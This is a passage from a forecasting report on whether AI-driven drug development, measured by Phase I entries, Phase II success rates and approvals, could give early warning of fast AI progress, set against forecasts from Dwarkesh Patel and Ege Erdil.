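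How much flat drug approvals should change a forecast depends mainly on how likely a slow takeoff is to raise approvals by 2030. If approvals stayed flat, someone who had thought that chance was even would go from 50% to 66% confident that takeoff won't be slow. But raising approvals that soon would require AI to have improved drugs that were already in trials, or to have greatly shortened those trials. AI-discovered drugs have not done measurably better in Phase II so far, and clinical development took longer in 2025 than in 2024.

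### Current forecasts and the drug delay

Forecasts of when AI will match human experts differ by more than a decade, and drug statistics would be a useful warning sign only if the later forecasts are right. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, and changed his mind largely because AI advanced so fast in mathematics. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

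The table compares these dates with the model of drug development above, in which AI starts producing better and more numerous molecules in 2026.

| Measure | First response | If Patel is right (2028–30) | If full automation comes in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research | Already under way | Possible warning | Possible warning |
| Candidates entering Phase I | 2028 | At about the same time | 12 years before |
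| Phase II success rate | 2033 | Too late | 7 years before |
| Drug approvals | 2038 | Too late | 2 years before |

The two years in the bottom row depend heavily on the size of the rise in approvals. A 20% rise would take about ten years to stand out from normal variation, which puts the warning well after 2040. In the earlier example of a doubling in good molecules from 2028, approvals were up by a third in 2035. A rise of that size would take about three years to stand out, giving warning by the end of 2037.

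A median of 2040 means an even chance that automation comes sooner. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself rapidly, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Drug approvals would give no warning in that case, and Phase II results probably wouldn't either.

If the shorter forecasts are right, drug statistics could still help answer a question the workshop left open. Some participants thought that AI able to automate AI research would soon be good at almost everything, while others thought it would need large amounts of new data, or many rounds of trial and error, in each new field. Medicine needs a lot of both. If AI research became highly automated in 2028 but the number and quality of new drug candidates hardly changed over the following years, the second group would probably be right, and governments would have more time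 to respond than the pace inside AI companies suggests.
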